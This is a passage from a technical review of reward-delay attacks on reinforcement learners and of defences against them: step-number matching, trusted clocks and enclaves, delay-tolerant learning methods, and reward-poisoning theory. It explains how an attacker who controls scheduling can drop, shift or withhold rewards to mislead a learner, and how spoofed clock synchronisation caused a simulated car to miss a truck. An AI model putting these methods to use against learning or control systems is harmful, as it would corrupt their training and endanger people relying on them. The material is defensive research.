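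The direction of the shift is also odd. Sarkar and colleagues write that the attacker can shift rewards "a bounded number of steps into the future", which suggests that the learner pairs a reward with a later action than the one that earned it, as in the general attack. In Algorithm 2, the learner pairs the surviving rewards with earlier actions. They reach the learner late because the attacker waits for the store to fill, but the learner then matches them to the oldest transitions it has.

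This changes what Q-learning learns. For example, the lamp made a one-step delay harmless in the one-state task, but it doesn't help if the learner pairs each action with the reward for the next action, because the learner hasn't chosen the next action yet. A learner that explores by coin toss then values both actions at 5, as it did without the lamp.

In Pong the effect should be the opposite. The winning shot comes so long before the point that a reward three or four steps early still comes after the shot. Dropping rewards shouldn't prevent learning either. The attacker can drop the reward for a won point if it falls in the older half of the store, which should happen about half the time. The other wins still count as 1 and losses as −1, so winning still looks better than losing. If the error resets with each delivery, Algorithm 2 should therefore slow learning in Pong without stopping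 it.

### Results

Sarkar and colleagues found that the order check did little to stop the attack. Under the trained shifting attack, the Pong learner scored near −20, winning about one point per game, which is barely better than without the check. In Breakout, they report that the score stayed far below what normal training achieves, but they don't give a figure.

The trained attack also beat a baseline that chose the drop index at random, and the gap widened as training went on. However, the random baseline picks an index from 0 to 4, while the options listed for the trained attack start at 1, so the trained attack may drop more rewards on average. Sarkar and colleagues don't mention a baseline that always picks 4, so it's unclear whether their attacker learned when to drop rewards or only to drop many.

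They repeated the test on networks that had already learned to play. The scores again fell exponentially under the trained attack, and random shifting did a lot of damage too.

The targeted version had a higher success rate than random shifting in both games, and this gap also grew during training. Sarkar and colleagues plot the rates but give no percentages in their text. The result is surprising because an attacker who can only delete rewards and shift the rest together has no obvious way to make standing still look good. Chance differences between runs may again explain some of the gap.

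The results make more sense if the leftover transitions wait for the next delivery. The error would then grow until the rewards were unrelated to the actions, and no learner could learn from them. The program used in the experiment may also have differed from the written algorithm. Either way, the experiment is fair evidence that an order check alone doesn't protect a learner, but poor evidence that a shift of a few steps is enough to ruin one.

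### Matching each reward to its transition

The learner in this experiment could detect the attack at the first delivery by comparing the reward's time stamp with the step of the transition waiting for a reward, but it doesn't make this comparison. When $r_4$ arrives, its stamp shows that it comes from step 4, while the waiting transition comes from step 1.

The following analysis has not been tested. The system could number every step, the reward software could copy that number into its output, and the learner could store each reward only in the transition with the same number. If a reward's number doesn't match the current transition, the learner can reject the reward or, if it has kept the matching transition, store the reward there.

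| What the attacker does | Check on order | Match by step number |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers rewards in shuffled order | Raises an alarm | Restores the right pairs |
| Delays every reward by eight steps | Notices nothing | Restores the right pairs |
| Drops three rewards and shifts the rest | Notices nothing | Restores five pairs and shows three gaps |
| Withholds chosen rewards | Notices nothing | Shows the gaps but can't fill them |
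| Makes the software score a newer image | Notices nothing | Notices nothing |

A stricter order check, which also required consecutive numbers, would catch the dropped rewards but would still miss the constant delay.

Matching rewards to steps by number may not need cryptography. Sarkar and colleagues' attacker can't change a reward, so it couldn't change a step number sent in the same message. A signature is needed only if the attacker can alter messages, and it has to cover the reward and the number together. Otherwise the attacker could attach a genuine number to the wrong reward.

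Matching would also help with ordinary faults. Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* that recent versions of the standard executor skip a run of a timed callback if it has fallen more than one period behind. Suppose a robot computes its reward in such a callback, and the learner gives the next reward to the next transition. A single skipped run then shifts every later reward onto the transition before the right one, until something resets the count. An attacker who dropped one reward would cause the same error.

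### Why step numbers are safer than clock times

A designer might prefer to match rewards and transitions by clock time, since ROS 2 already has tools for this. One of them pairs messages from different sensors if their time stamps are close enough. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, show how an attacker can defeat it. (One of the paper's authors, Ning Zhang, also worked on the reward delay paper.)

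The test network had a camera node, a node for lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and a node that combined their readings. The third node accepted a pair of messages if their time stamps differed by at most 0.1 seconds. The attacker joined the protocol that keeps the nodes' clocks in step, claimed to have the best clock, and became the reference for all the others. It then set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds, without changing the readings. Readings from quite different moments now got similar stamps, so the third node combined them.

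Even small errors of this kind can matter. When Shahriar and colleagues made lidar data one frame late in a separate test on recorded driving data, one detector's average precision for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7. They also sent old lidar readings with fresh time stamps to a simulated car running Autoware's driving software. The car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. Neither test used rewards or a physical car, but a learner that matched rewards by clock time would depend on the same stamps.

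The 0.1-second tolerance is also a weakness, because it covers three steps at 30 steps a second. If an attacker withholds one reward, the tool could accept another from up to three steps away, even when every clock is right. Step numbers avoid both problems because they don't depend on a clock and can be matched exactly.

Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed time stamps from hardware clocks and sequence numbers that can only increase, and note that these measures add overhead. They also trained a detector to detect when camera and lidar data no longer match. On two datasets, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 for constant shifts and 0.92 and 0.88 for random ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar detector for rewards seems harder to build, because a reward is a single number and offers far less to compare than an image.

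### What matching can't stop

An attacker can still withhold rewards altogether. If each action in a state always earns the same reward, this only slows the learner down, because the rewards that do arrive are still correct. If rewards vary, the attacker can choose which ones the learner sees.

In a one-state task, action A might give a reward of 1 on 60% of tries and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5.9. If the attacker withholds half of A's 1s and the learner leaves out every transition whose reward is missing, the learner records 30 ones and 40 zeros from every 100 tries of A, an average of 0.43. It then values A at 4.93 and B at 5, so it ranks B higher. If the learner tries both actions equally often, the attacker has withheld only 15% of all rewards.

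The learner can at least detect withheld rewards, since each one leaves a gap at a known time step. It could stop training when too many rewards are missing, or when one action loses many more than another. The attacker could then force training to stop, but would find it harder to corrupt it unnoticed. The learner shouldn't fill the gaps with zeros, because that would turn withheld 1s into 0s.

A reward can also have the right time stamp but the wrong score for the action if the reward software runs late and reads new sensor data. Suppose the car steers towards the kerb at step 10, but the attacker delays the software until step 13. The software then reads the latest camera image, which shows the car back in the middle of the lane, and returns a good score labelled "step 10".

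The remedy is to number each image when the camera takes it and have the reward software score the image with the right number instead of the latest one. If that image is gone by the time the software runs, the software should return nothing, so that the reward is missing rather than false. A stamp that the software adds when it finishes would not help. In Shahriar and colleagues' test network, for example, the nodes stamped each message when they sent it. A reward node that did the same would record when it finished scoring, but not which image it scored.

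Numbered images also don't show whether an action had taken effect by the time the camera took the picture. An attacker who controls the scheduler might well be able to delay the steering command instead of the reward.

### Can the system trust its own clock?

Step numbers are enough to pair rewards with transitions, but measuring how old the sensor data was or how long the software waited requires a clock that the attacker can't change. In *SoK*, a survey of clock security, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) argue that most research has concentrated on attacks over the network and neglected attacks by privileged software on the device itself. They describe how an intruder with privileged access could give each of a car's sensors a different time. An attacker who reached the scheduler by breaking into the operating system's kernel would have this access.

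One response is to run the sensitive program in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system can't read or alter. But the clock is often outside the enclave. For example, on small devices with RISC-V processors, a protected program can read a hardware counter directly, but any firmware with the highest privileges can reset that counter, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026). The same paper describes a second counter, which records how long a program has spent running in its enclave. A reward program could compare the two to work out how long the scheduler had kept it waiting, provided the firmware can be trusted.

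*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker much like the one in the reward delay paper, who controls scheduling and can delay messages but can't alter what happens inside the enclave. It reviews an earlier system, T3E, which gets its time from a separate security chip. Each verified stamp takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, often too long for a robot to get a new one at each step of its control loop. T3E lets programs use a stamp several times, but then rewards from neighbouring steps could carry the same stamp.

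In TriHaRd, enclaves on different machines instead check their clocks against one another and against a remote time server. An enclave whose clock fails the checks stops giving out the time. The design tolerates attackers on just under half of the machines. These precautions matter because an earlier design, Triad, let a single compromised machine push honest machines' clocks arbitrarily far ahead, as *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) showed.

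Such a service needs a cluster of servers, a connection to the time server, and a processor core on each machine that does little except monitor the clock. These requirements may be acceptable in a data centre, but they are demanding for a single robot. Nasrullah and Anwar also object that existing services of this kind require the programs that use them to run inside the enclave, where one untrustworthy program endangers everything else.

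### Guaranteeing that the reward is on time

Sarkar and colleagues go further than time stamps and call for "hardware and software-level synchrony assurance". They expect this will often need hardware support. They don't propose a design, and the two papers they cite at that point are about attacks on timing.

On the software side, Casini and colleagues describe more than six years of research on making ROS 2 predictable. The standard executor makes this difficult because it collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each to completion, and looks for new ones only after finishing the batch. An urgent callback that becomes ready just after the executor looks must wait for the whole batch, even if everything in it is less important. Researchers have calculated limits on how long these waits can last and how old data can become, and have built alternative schedulers with better limits. Giving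 timed callbacks their own threads also helps, although Casini and colleagues warn that this may not be feasible in complex systems.

This work could keep rewards on time when a computer is busy. It does little against an attacker who has replaced the executor, because the calculated limits hold only for the scheduler the researchers analysed.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) assumes instead that the operating system may be compromised. Its system, PEARTS, uses a protected part of a small processor to watch a chosen program run. When the program finishes, PEARTS signs a report containing the program's output, a fingerprint of its code, the unique request that started it, and a timestamped log of every interruption.

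A learner could use PEARTS to get trustworthy rewards. It would include the step number in its request, so that the signature tied the reward to that step, and reject any reward whose log showed too long a pause. It would also have to time the whole exchange itself, because the log covers only the run, and an attacker could delay its start. Joia Neto and colleagues didn't design PEARTS for rewards, so this use is speculative.

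In tests on eight programs, each running with no other task, PEARTS increased the running time by 10.6% to 19.8%. The overhead grew roughly in line with the number of other tasks on the processor. An increase of 10.6% to 19.8% is modest for a program that reads a simple sensor, but the processors PEARTS is designed for have only dozens of kilobytes of memory, far too little to compute a lane-following reward from camera images. PEARTS also leaves scheduling to the ordinary operating system, so an attacker who controls that operating system can still delay a reward, and the signed log only lets the learner detect the delay.

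## Can a learner be designed to cope with late rewards?

A learner that knows which action earned a late reward can wait for the reward and lose little. If it doesn't know, it can repeat the same behaviour for much longer than the delay, or add up many rewards before it judges an action. These methods can correct for a constant delay and some random ones. They were built for ordinary delays, such as hotel guests who cancel late, and the main studies of them didn't include an attacker, so their performance against one has to be inferred from how they work. The calculations below for the one-state and four-state tasks do not come from those studies.

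### Waiting for the reward

If each late reward comes with a record of the step that earned it, the learner can set each transition aside until its reward arrives, since Q-learning can learn from transitions in any order. If rewards are at most eight steps late, the learner never holds more than about eight transitions at a time.

Hotels face the same problem, with delays of days. In *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, Shen and Jaillet (2026) trained deep Q-networks to set room prices. A hotel knows the price of a booking at once, but the guest may cancel or change it 1 to 14 days later, and these changes make up 20–40% of total revenue. The cash flow on any day therefore mixes new bookings with changes to old ones. A learner that used this cash flow as the reward would attribute the loss of a booking made last week to today's price.

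The hotel's records link each cancellation to its booking, so one of Shen and Jaillet's learners holds every transition in a "maturity buffer" until the full reward is known. The other learner fills in the missing part of the reward without waiting. It uses a customer-choice model, a formula that uses details such as the room type and booking date to predict how likely a guest is to cancel or change. Shen and Jaillet fitted this model to 61,619 real bookings and then left it fixed. Both learners trained in a simulator based on the same bookings, with 13 prices to choose from.

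| Test | Revenue with the choice model, compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| Same conditions in training and testing | No detectable difference |
| Demand or competition changes after training (ten comparisons) | 5.9% to 12.4% higher in five, 3.9% and 9.6% lower in two |
| Customers behave in ways the model can't represent (three simulators) | 1.4% to 2.6% lower in all three |

The first row shows that, even after only ten training episodes, the learner that waited up to two weeks for its rewards earned about as much as the one that guessed them.

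The second row comes from the main experiment, which accounts for nearly all of the 1,088 training runs that Shen and Jaillet count, and its results are harder to interpret. The largest gain, 12.4%, came when demand fell by 15%. Another gain, of 11.4%, was a smaller loss, because both learners lost money when demand halved. Neither of the two drops in revenue remains statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The 5.9% gain probably shouldn't count as significant either, because Shen and Jaillet mark its uncorrected p-value as below 0.05 but not below 0.01, and their correction would require a value below about 0.008. They credit the gains to the model's structure, which lets it extrapolate to new conditions, but don't explain the two drops.

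In the third row, the model makes the wrong kind of assumption about customers, such as treating them as one population when there are two groups with different attitudes to price. More training can't fix this, because every new transition contains the same kind of wrong guess. For Q-learning with a table, Shen and Jaillet prove that if the model predicts the next state correctly and its average reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the Q-values end up wrong by at most about $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 in the reward can become an error of 1 in a Q-value, which is the whole gap between A and B in the one-state task.

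The choice model might help against a delay attack, although Shen and Jaillet didn't study this. A learner that never uses late rewards can't pair them with the wrong action, so the attacker would have to interfere with the records used to fit the model. But Shen and Jaillet also recommend checking the model against real outcomes, and going back to waiting for those outcomes if its predictions get worse. An attacker who delayed the outcomes could keep the hotel from noticing that the predictions had worsened.

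### How much does waiting cost?

Until a delayed reward arrives, the learner acts on old information. Theorists measure the effect on performance as *regret*, the total reward of the best single policy chosen in hindsight minus the learner's total reward. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the learner's average reward per episode approaches that of the best policy.

Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, prove bounds on regret for a learner that plays $K$ episodes. An adversary sets the delays and the costs, and the costs can change from one episode to the next. The learner finds out what episode $k$ cost only at the end of episode $k + d_k$. $D$ is the sum of the delays $d_k$.

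If the learner eventually sees the loss for every action in every state, its regret is at most about $\sqrt{K+D}$, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the task. If it sees only the losses for the actions it took, the bound rises to about $(K+D)^{2/3}$.

Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and the feedback on each one comes eight episodes late, so $D$ is 80,000. Then $\sqrt{K+D}$ is 300, compared with 100 without the delay. The delay triples the regret, but the average per episode is still only 0.03 and keeps falling as training goes on.

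To show why the total delay adds so little, the proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that gets its feedback immediately and even sees one episode ahead. The two policies differ only because some feedback is still on its way, and each missing piece would have changed the policy by a small amount set by the learning rate $\eta$. Feedback that arrives $d_k$ episodes late is missing for $d_k$ episodes, so the missing pieces add up to $D$ over training. The extra loss is therefore at most about $\eta(K+D)$. A small $\eta$ reduces this loss but slows even the imaginary learner, which adds a loss of about $1/\eta$. Setting $\eta$ to $1/\sqrt{K+D}$ balances the two losses and gives the $\sqrt{K+D}$ bound.

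The argument relies on each reward staying labelled with the state and action that earned it. A correctly labelled reward that arrives late makes the learner's policy out of date, but it never teaches the learner a false value. Mispaired rewards can teach false values, and the resulting losses can keep growing. In the four-state task, a learner that has come to prefer B loses 1 every time it picks B in state 1, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of training.

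Delay does even less harm if rewards follow a fixed distribution, as they do in most ordinary tasks. Lancewicki and colleagues show that the total harm then depends on the longest delay and hardly grows with further training. To get this result, the learner has to act at random in any state for which it has received too little feedback.

An attacker might withhold the feedback on one episode forever. This would ruin a simpler method that runs a separate copy of the learner for each possible delay, because its regret depends on the worst delay. Lancewicki and colleagues' learner ignores any feedback delayed by more than a limit $\beta$. It ignores at most $D/\beta$ episodes, because each one adds more than $\beta$ to the total delay $D$.

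The theorem's adversary is weaker than the attacker in the reward delay paper. It fixes all the delays before training starts, so it can't react to what the learner does, and it can't remove the labels. Its delays are also counted in whole episodes. A reward that comes eight steps late but within the same episode counts as on time, because the learner reads the record only when the episode ends. The only experiment in the main text used random delays, averaging ten episodes, in a small grid world, where the learner did much better than two generic ways of handling delay.

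### Rewards without labels

An online shop may know that a customer bought something but not which of several adverts persuaded them. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in its simplest form, a *bandit*, or task with one state and several actions. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives after a random delay. At each step, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive, not which actions earned them.

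The proposed solution is to repeat each action many times in a row. In the one-state task, where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, suppose every reward arrives eight steps late. If the learner alternates between 100 steps of A and 100 steps of B, only the first eight rewards in each block belong to the other action. It records an average reward of 0.92 for A and 0.08 for B, whereas it would record 0.5 for both if it chose actions by coin toss.

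The full algorithm works in rounds:

1. The learner plays each remaining action in one long block.
2. It averages the rewards that arrived during each action's blocks.
3. It eliminates any action whose average is well below the best.
4. It plays one of the surviving actions for a while and ignores the rewards, so that late rewards from the last round don't distort the next.
5. It starts again with a smaller margin for elimination, which requires more plays of each action.

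To choose the block lengths, the learner needs to know the average delay, or at least an upper limit on it. If the delays also have a known maximum that is not too large, the learner's regret over $T$ steps with $N$ actions is at most about $\sqrt{NT\log N}$ plus $N$ times the average delay. A learner that sees the labels has nearly the same bound. Losing the labels therefore adds little regret in the long run, provided the learner can organise its behaviour to make up for them.

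Pike-Burke and colleagues tested this with two actions that gave a reward 50% and 60% of the time, over 250,000 steps and 200 repetitions. The regret settled at a constant multiple of that of an algorithm given the labels. Learning was slower when delays varied widely. In one such test, a version of the algorithm that used the variance of the delay eliminated the worse action only near the end.

The delays in these tests were random and unrelated to the rewards. (*Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2021) studies an adversarial version of the problem.) Blocks should still give some protection against an attacker who can only reorder rewards, because changing the order inside a block doesn't change its sum. Only rewards that cross from one block into the next can change it. If the attacker can delay a reward by at most $\delta$ steps, the average over a block of $n$ steps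 is wrong by at most $\delta/n$. With a limit of eight steps and a block of 1,000, the error is at most 0.008.

Pike-Burke and colleagues use the same bound in the simplest version of their analysis, where the cause of the delays doesn't matter. Their sharper results need random delays, because they assume that the rewards leaving a block roughly balance those entering it. An attacker who can also drop rewards defeats the method altogether, because dropping every 1 that the learner earns makes A look exactly like B.

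### When actions change the state

Repeating an action works in a bandit because the learner stays in the same state. Steering a car changes its state, and a car that steers left 100 times in a row leaves the road. In the four-state task, the learner can't even take A twice in a row, because A leads from state 1 to a state with no choice of action.

The learner can instead follow each policy for many steps and compare their average rewards. In the four-state task, it could follow "take A in state 1" for 1,000 steps, then "take B in state 1" for another 1,000. The average reward per step is 1.5 under the first policy and 1.25 under the second. A one-step delay moves at most one reward across the boundary between the two runs, which changes either average by no more than 0.005. The learner therefore still correctly ranks A above B, whereas ordinary Q-learning with the same delay rated B higher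 by 2.1.

But there are far too many policies to try. A task with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million. Q-learning avoids this problem by learning about each state separately, which works only because it can match each reward to the right state. A learner that doesn't rely on this matching needs either much more experience or a method that falls between evaluating single actions and evaluating whole policies.

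### Adding up several rewards

One middle way is the n-step return, which adds up $n$ rewards before it turns to the estimated value of the state the learner has reached:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

According to Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, one solution to delay is to use sequences of steps that are longer than the delay. The algebra shows why this helps. If every reward arrives $d$ steps late and $n$ is greater than $d$, the rewards that the learner adds up are

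$$\left(r_{t-d} + \cdots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{t-1}\right) + \gamma^d\left(r_t + \cdots + \gamma^{n-d-1} r_{t+n-d-1}\right).$$

The first bracket contains rewards for earlier actions. Under a fixed policy that looks only at the current state, these are the same on average for every action in that state, so they add noise but don't favour any action. The second bracket starts with the action's own reward, multiplied by $\gamma^d$. If $n$ is $d$ or less, the action's own reward is not in the sum.

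The effect on the one-state task, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and actions chosen by coin toss, is as follows:

| How rewards arrive | A's lead with one reward per update | A's lead with nine |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 1 |
| All eight steps late | 0 | 0.43 |
| Random pick from the latest eight | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Chosen against the learner | −1 | −1 |

Summing nine rewards breaks the tie that a constant delay causes and recovers most of the lead that random delivery hides. In the four-state task with a one-step delay, a two-step return puts A ahead by 0.9.

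It does not protect against an attacker who chooses the order of the rewards and always has the right one stored. The later rewards in the sum depend on later coin tosses, so their average is the same after either action, and the average sum for B is still higher by 1.

Longer returns are noisier even without an attacker. With an eight-step delay, each sum in the one-state task includes eight unrelated rewards. If the sums were independent, the learner would need to try each action about 46 times before A's lead reached twice its standard error, compared with once when rewards are punctual.

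Another problem is that the last $d$ rewards haven't arrived when the learner stops adding, so the value of the final state has to stand in for them. That value is an average over everything that usually leads to the state, so it can indicate the wrong reward, as happened with state 4. A larger $n$ gives this error less weight.

Replay makes matters worse because the later actions in a stored sequence come from an old policy, so the sum measures how well that policy did. Using only fresh data avoids this but, as Ramstedt and colleagues point out, requires much more data. Their method reuses old sequences. When observations and actions are late by known amounts, there is a known number of steps during which a new action can't affect what the learner sees. For those steps, the program can replace the old policy's actions with the current policy's and keep the recorded rewards. This doesn't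 work against an attacker who delays only the rewards, because actions still take effect immediately.

### Delays that depend on the size of the reward

So far, the delay has been the same for good and bad rewards unless an attacker intervened. In practice, the delay may depend on whether the reward is good or bad. For example, a hotel gets the money for a booking at once but learns of a cancellation later.

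Suppose action A gives a reward of either 2 or −4 with equal probability, an average of −1, while B always gives 0. The gains arrive on time, but the losses arrive one step late. A learner that chooses between A and B by coin toss and records whatever reward arrives at each step will credit A with all its gains, an average of 1 per try. On average, it will split the losses equally between A and B, because it has tossed the coin again by the time they arrive. It therefore ends up valuing A above B by 1, although A is worse by 1. If every reward arrived one step late, it would value the two actions equally.

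A two-step return corrects the order in this example because it includes A's losses at a weight of 0.9, which puts A behind by 0.8. Waiting also works if the losses are labeled. Lancewicki and colleagues give this kind of dependence between costs and delays as one reason for letting an adversary set both, so their bounds cover it. But a learner that stops waiting for rewards after a time limit would discard more losses than gains, and its estimates would stay too high however long it trained.

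An attacker could create the same pattern by delaying only the low rewards. The attacker would have to read the rewards, but not the learner's network.

### Scoring whole episodes

A learner can avoid having to match each reward to an action by adding up all the rewards in an episode without discounting. The total doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, so an attacker can't change it by shuffling them within the episode. The attacker can still lower or raise the total by dropping some rewards.

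Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks from such totals alone. Their method makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and lets each copy play an episode. It then changes the parameters in the direction of the noise that led to high scores:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \epsilon_i$$

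Here $F_i$ is the total reward of copy $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is its noise, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The method does not learn Q-values or store transitions.

Salimans and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are "invariant to action frequency and delayed rewards". They base the claim about delayed rewards on the formula, which uses only the total reward, and don't test it. Their closest experiment varied how often the player acts. In Pong, they let each action last one, two, three or four frames, and the network learned about equally fast each time.

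The argument is sound if every reward arrives before the program adds up the score. But a game of Pong always ends with a point, and if rewards come eight steps late and the program stops counting when the game ends, it always misses that point. A 21–15 win then scores 5 instead of 6. This would hardly matter to Salimans and colleagues' program, which uses only the ranking of the scores. The missing point changes the ranking only by making a one-point win tie with a one-point loss.

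Delays could do more harm in other tasks. To keep its processors busy, the program cuts off long episodes, for example at twice the average length, and any reward that hasn't arrived by then is lost. If a task gives one large reward at the end, a short delay could remove the whole score. If an attacker drops every reward, all the copies score zero and learning stops.

The method also needs labels that match each score to the copy that earned it. Salimans and colleagues spread the work over as many as 1,440 workers, which send one another their scores. If an attacker on that network got the scores credited to the wrong copies, mispairing rewards with episodes instead of with actions, the scores would be unrelated to the noise they were multiplied by, and the parameter changes would average out to zero.

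Whether the method is a practical replacement for Q-learning depends on the task. On most Atari games, it needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, a standard method of the time, to reach a similar result. It got a perfect 21 in Pong but only 9.5 in Breakout, for which Salimans and colleagues list a DQN score of 303.9. Using it to protect a Breakout player from late rewards would therefore produce a poor player even when rewards arrived on time.

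### Why methods for late observations don't help

Most research on delay in reinforcement learning is about observations that reach the learner late or actions that take effect late. Such delays are a practical problem, and Liotet cites work on a real robot in which they were one of the two main obstacles to learning. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* by Alves Neto, has categories for delays in observations, actions and communication between agents, and for random delays and lost messages, but none for late rewards.

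The standard remedy is to add past actions to the state. If the learner sees each state $\Delta$ steps late, it works with

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1}).$$

For example, a driver who sees a picture from three steps ago and remembers the last three steering movements can work out roughly where the car is now. Adding the remembered movements to the state restores the Markov condition, so ordinary Q-learning can be used on the larger state.

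*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) explicitly assumes that each reward arrives together with its state, so that an early reward can't reveal information about a state the learner hasn't seen yet. State and reward are then equally late but still match. Because the method assumes this match, it doesn't repair mispaired rewards.

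In a reward delay attack, the states arrive on time, so $\Delta$ is zero and the formula adds no actions to the learner's state. If the states are also late but the rewards are even later, the added actions don't go back far enough to include the one that earned the reward.

A designer could add past states and actions to the learner's state specifically to deal with late rewards. This would fix a constant delay in the same way the lamp did in the one-state task, but the number of possible states grows quickly. Pong has six actions, so there are about 1.7 million sequences of eight actions. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each sequence, but it still has more to learn. The extra information is useless if the attacker chooses the order in which rewards arrive, because the attacker can deliver a 0 with every A whatever the learner remembers.

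Random delays need a further step, because the learner can't tell in advance how old the next observation will be. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that holds every observation until the longest possible delay has passed, which turns a random delay into a constant one. In simulated robot tasks with delays of up to 5, 10 and 20 steps, this worked better than earlier methods. To apply the same rule to rewards, holding each one until it is exactly eight steps old, the learner would have to know when each reward was earned. With that knowledge, it could put the reward in the right transition straight away.

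## Do defences against corrupted rewards work against delayed ones?

When a reward arrives late, the learner stores it with the wrong transition. If the learner should have recorded $r_t$ but the attacker delivers $r_k$ from an earlier step, the effect is the same as adding $r_k - r_t$ to the correct reward. A reward delay attack is therefore a restricted form of reward poisoning in which every change is the difference between two genuine rewards. If the attacker drops no rewards, the changes nearly cancel out over time, so the learner's average reward looks normal.

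A defence that stopped every attacker who can change rewards by as much as a delay does would also stop the delay attacker. But most defences assume that false rewards are rare or extreme, and late rewards may be neither. The defences below were not designed for late rewards, and the papers do not contain the calculations used here to apply them to delay.

### What unrestricted poisoning achieves

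Besides the threshold above which an attacker can force a chosen policy, Zhang and colleagues proved a lower one, below which the learner eventually settles on the best policy whatever the attacker does. This safe threshold is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times (\text{smallest lead of a best action over the runner-up}).$$

In the one-state task, A leads B by 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the learner is safe if every reward changes by less than 0.05. But a delay attack can change a reward by 1.

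The gap exists in other tasks too. If the largest and smallest rewards differ by $R$, no two Q-values differ by more than $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the safe threshold is never above $R/2$. An attacker who can swap a largest reward with a smallest one changes each by $R$. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are better than the others by a wide margin, but multiplying all the rewards by ten to widen the margin would also multiply a delay attacker's changes by ten.

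The certificate could cover a delay attack only where rewards change slowly. Suppose a lane-following reward changes by at most 0.01 per step. An eight-step delay then changes it by at most 0.08. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner is guaranteed to be safe if the best action in every state leads the next best by more than 1.6 in value. But when rewards change this slowly, one bad steering command followed by good driving probably lowers the return by far less than 1.6, too little to meet that condition.

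Reading the learner's Q-table can make an unrestricted attack much faster. An attack that doesn't use the table has to wait until the learner has explored enough, which can take exponentially many steps in the number of states. Zhang and colleagues' fast adaptive attack, which uses the table, needs only polynomially many steps if there are few target states. It handles the target states one at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the start. For each, it teaches the learner a route to the state and then the wrong action there, while preserving the actions already taught.

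The fast attack works quickly because it can change rewards by very large amounts. At each step, it picks a reward that gives the attacker's chosen action the highest value in a single update. Suppose the one-state learner has the correct values, 10 for A and 9 for B, and a learning rate of 0.1. When it takes B, an update with the true reward leaves B at 9. To raise B above 10 in one update, the attacker has to add more than 10 to the reward, and the proof requires that such changes have no limit. A delay attacker can deliver only rewards of 0 and 1. It can read the Q-table and adapt to it, but it can change the values only a little at a time, so the proof of fast success doesn't apply.

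### When is poisoning cheap?

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask which tasks an attacker can poison with small total changes to the rewards. They study linear decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and action. An ordinary table is a special case with one feature for each entry. They call a task attackable if the attacker can make any learner with slowly growing regret follow the target policy in nearly every episode, while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

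Their test is an optimisation problem. It looks for a false set of reward weights that satisfies three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action beats every other action by some margin.
- The rewards for the target actions stay as they were.
- The weights stay within a fixed size.

The task can be attacked exactly when the largest possible margin is above zero. Under the second condition, the attacker has to change rewards only when the learner doesn't take the action the attacker wants, which happens less and less often.

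A small example shows how a task can be hard to attack. Suppose a learner assumes that an action's reward is its feature times an unknown weight. Action A has feature 1, action B has feature 0.5, and the true weight is 1, so their rewards are 1 and 0.5. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B has to leave B's reward at 0.5, but from that reward the learner infers that the weight is 1 and that A's reward should be 1. The learner therefore keeps going back to A, and the attacker has to corrupt A's reward each time.

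Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, Mountain Car and Pendulum, after training a program to describe each one with linear features. They collected 100 descriptions for which the attack was predicted to succeed and 100 for which it was predicted to fail, and ran up to 20,000 episodes on each. The learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where success was predicted, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where failure was predicted. The same task could get either prediction, depending on the description the program learned, and the researchers warn that a prediction may not hold for the original task.

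Robustness to corrupted rewards gives little assurance against delayed ones. It means that a successful attack must make changes whose total grows in proportion to the length of training, and an attacker can do that just by delaying rewards. In the one-state task, delaying every reward by one step changes half of them when the learner chooses by coin toss.

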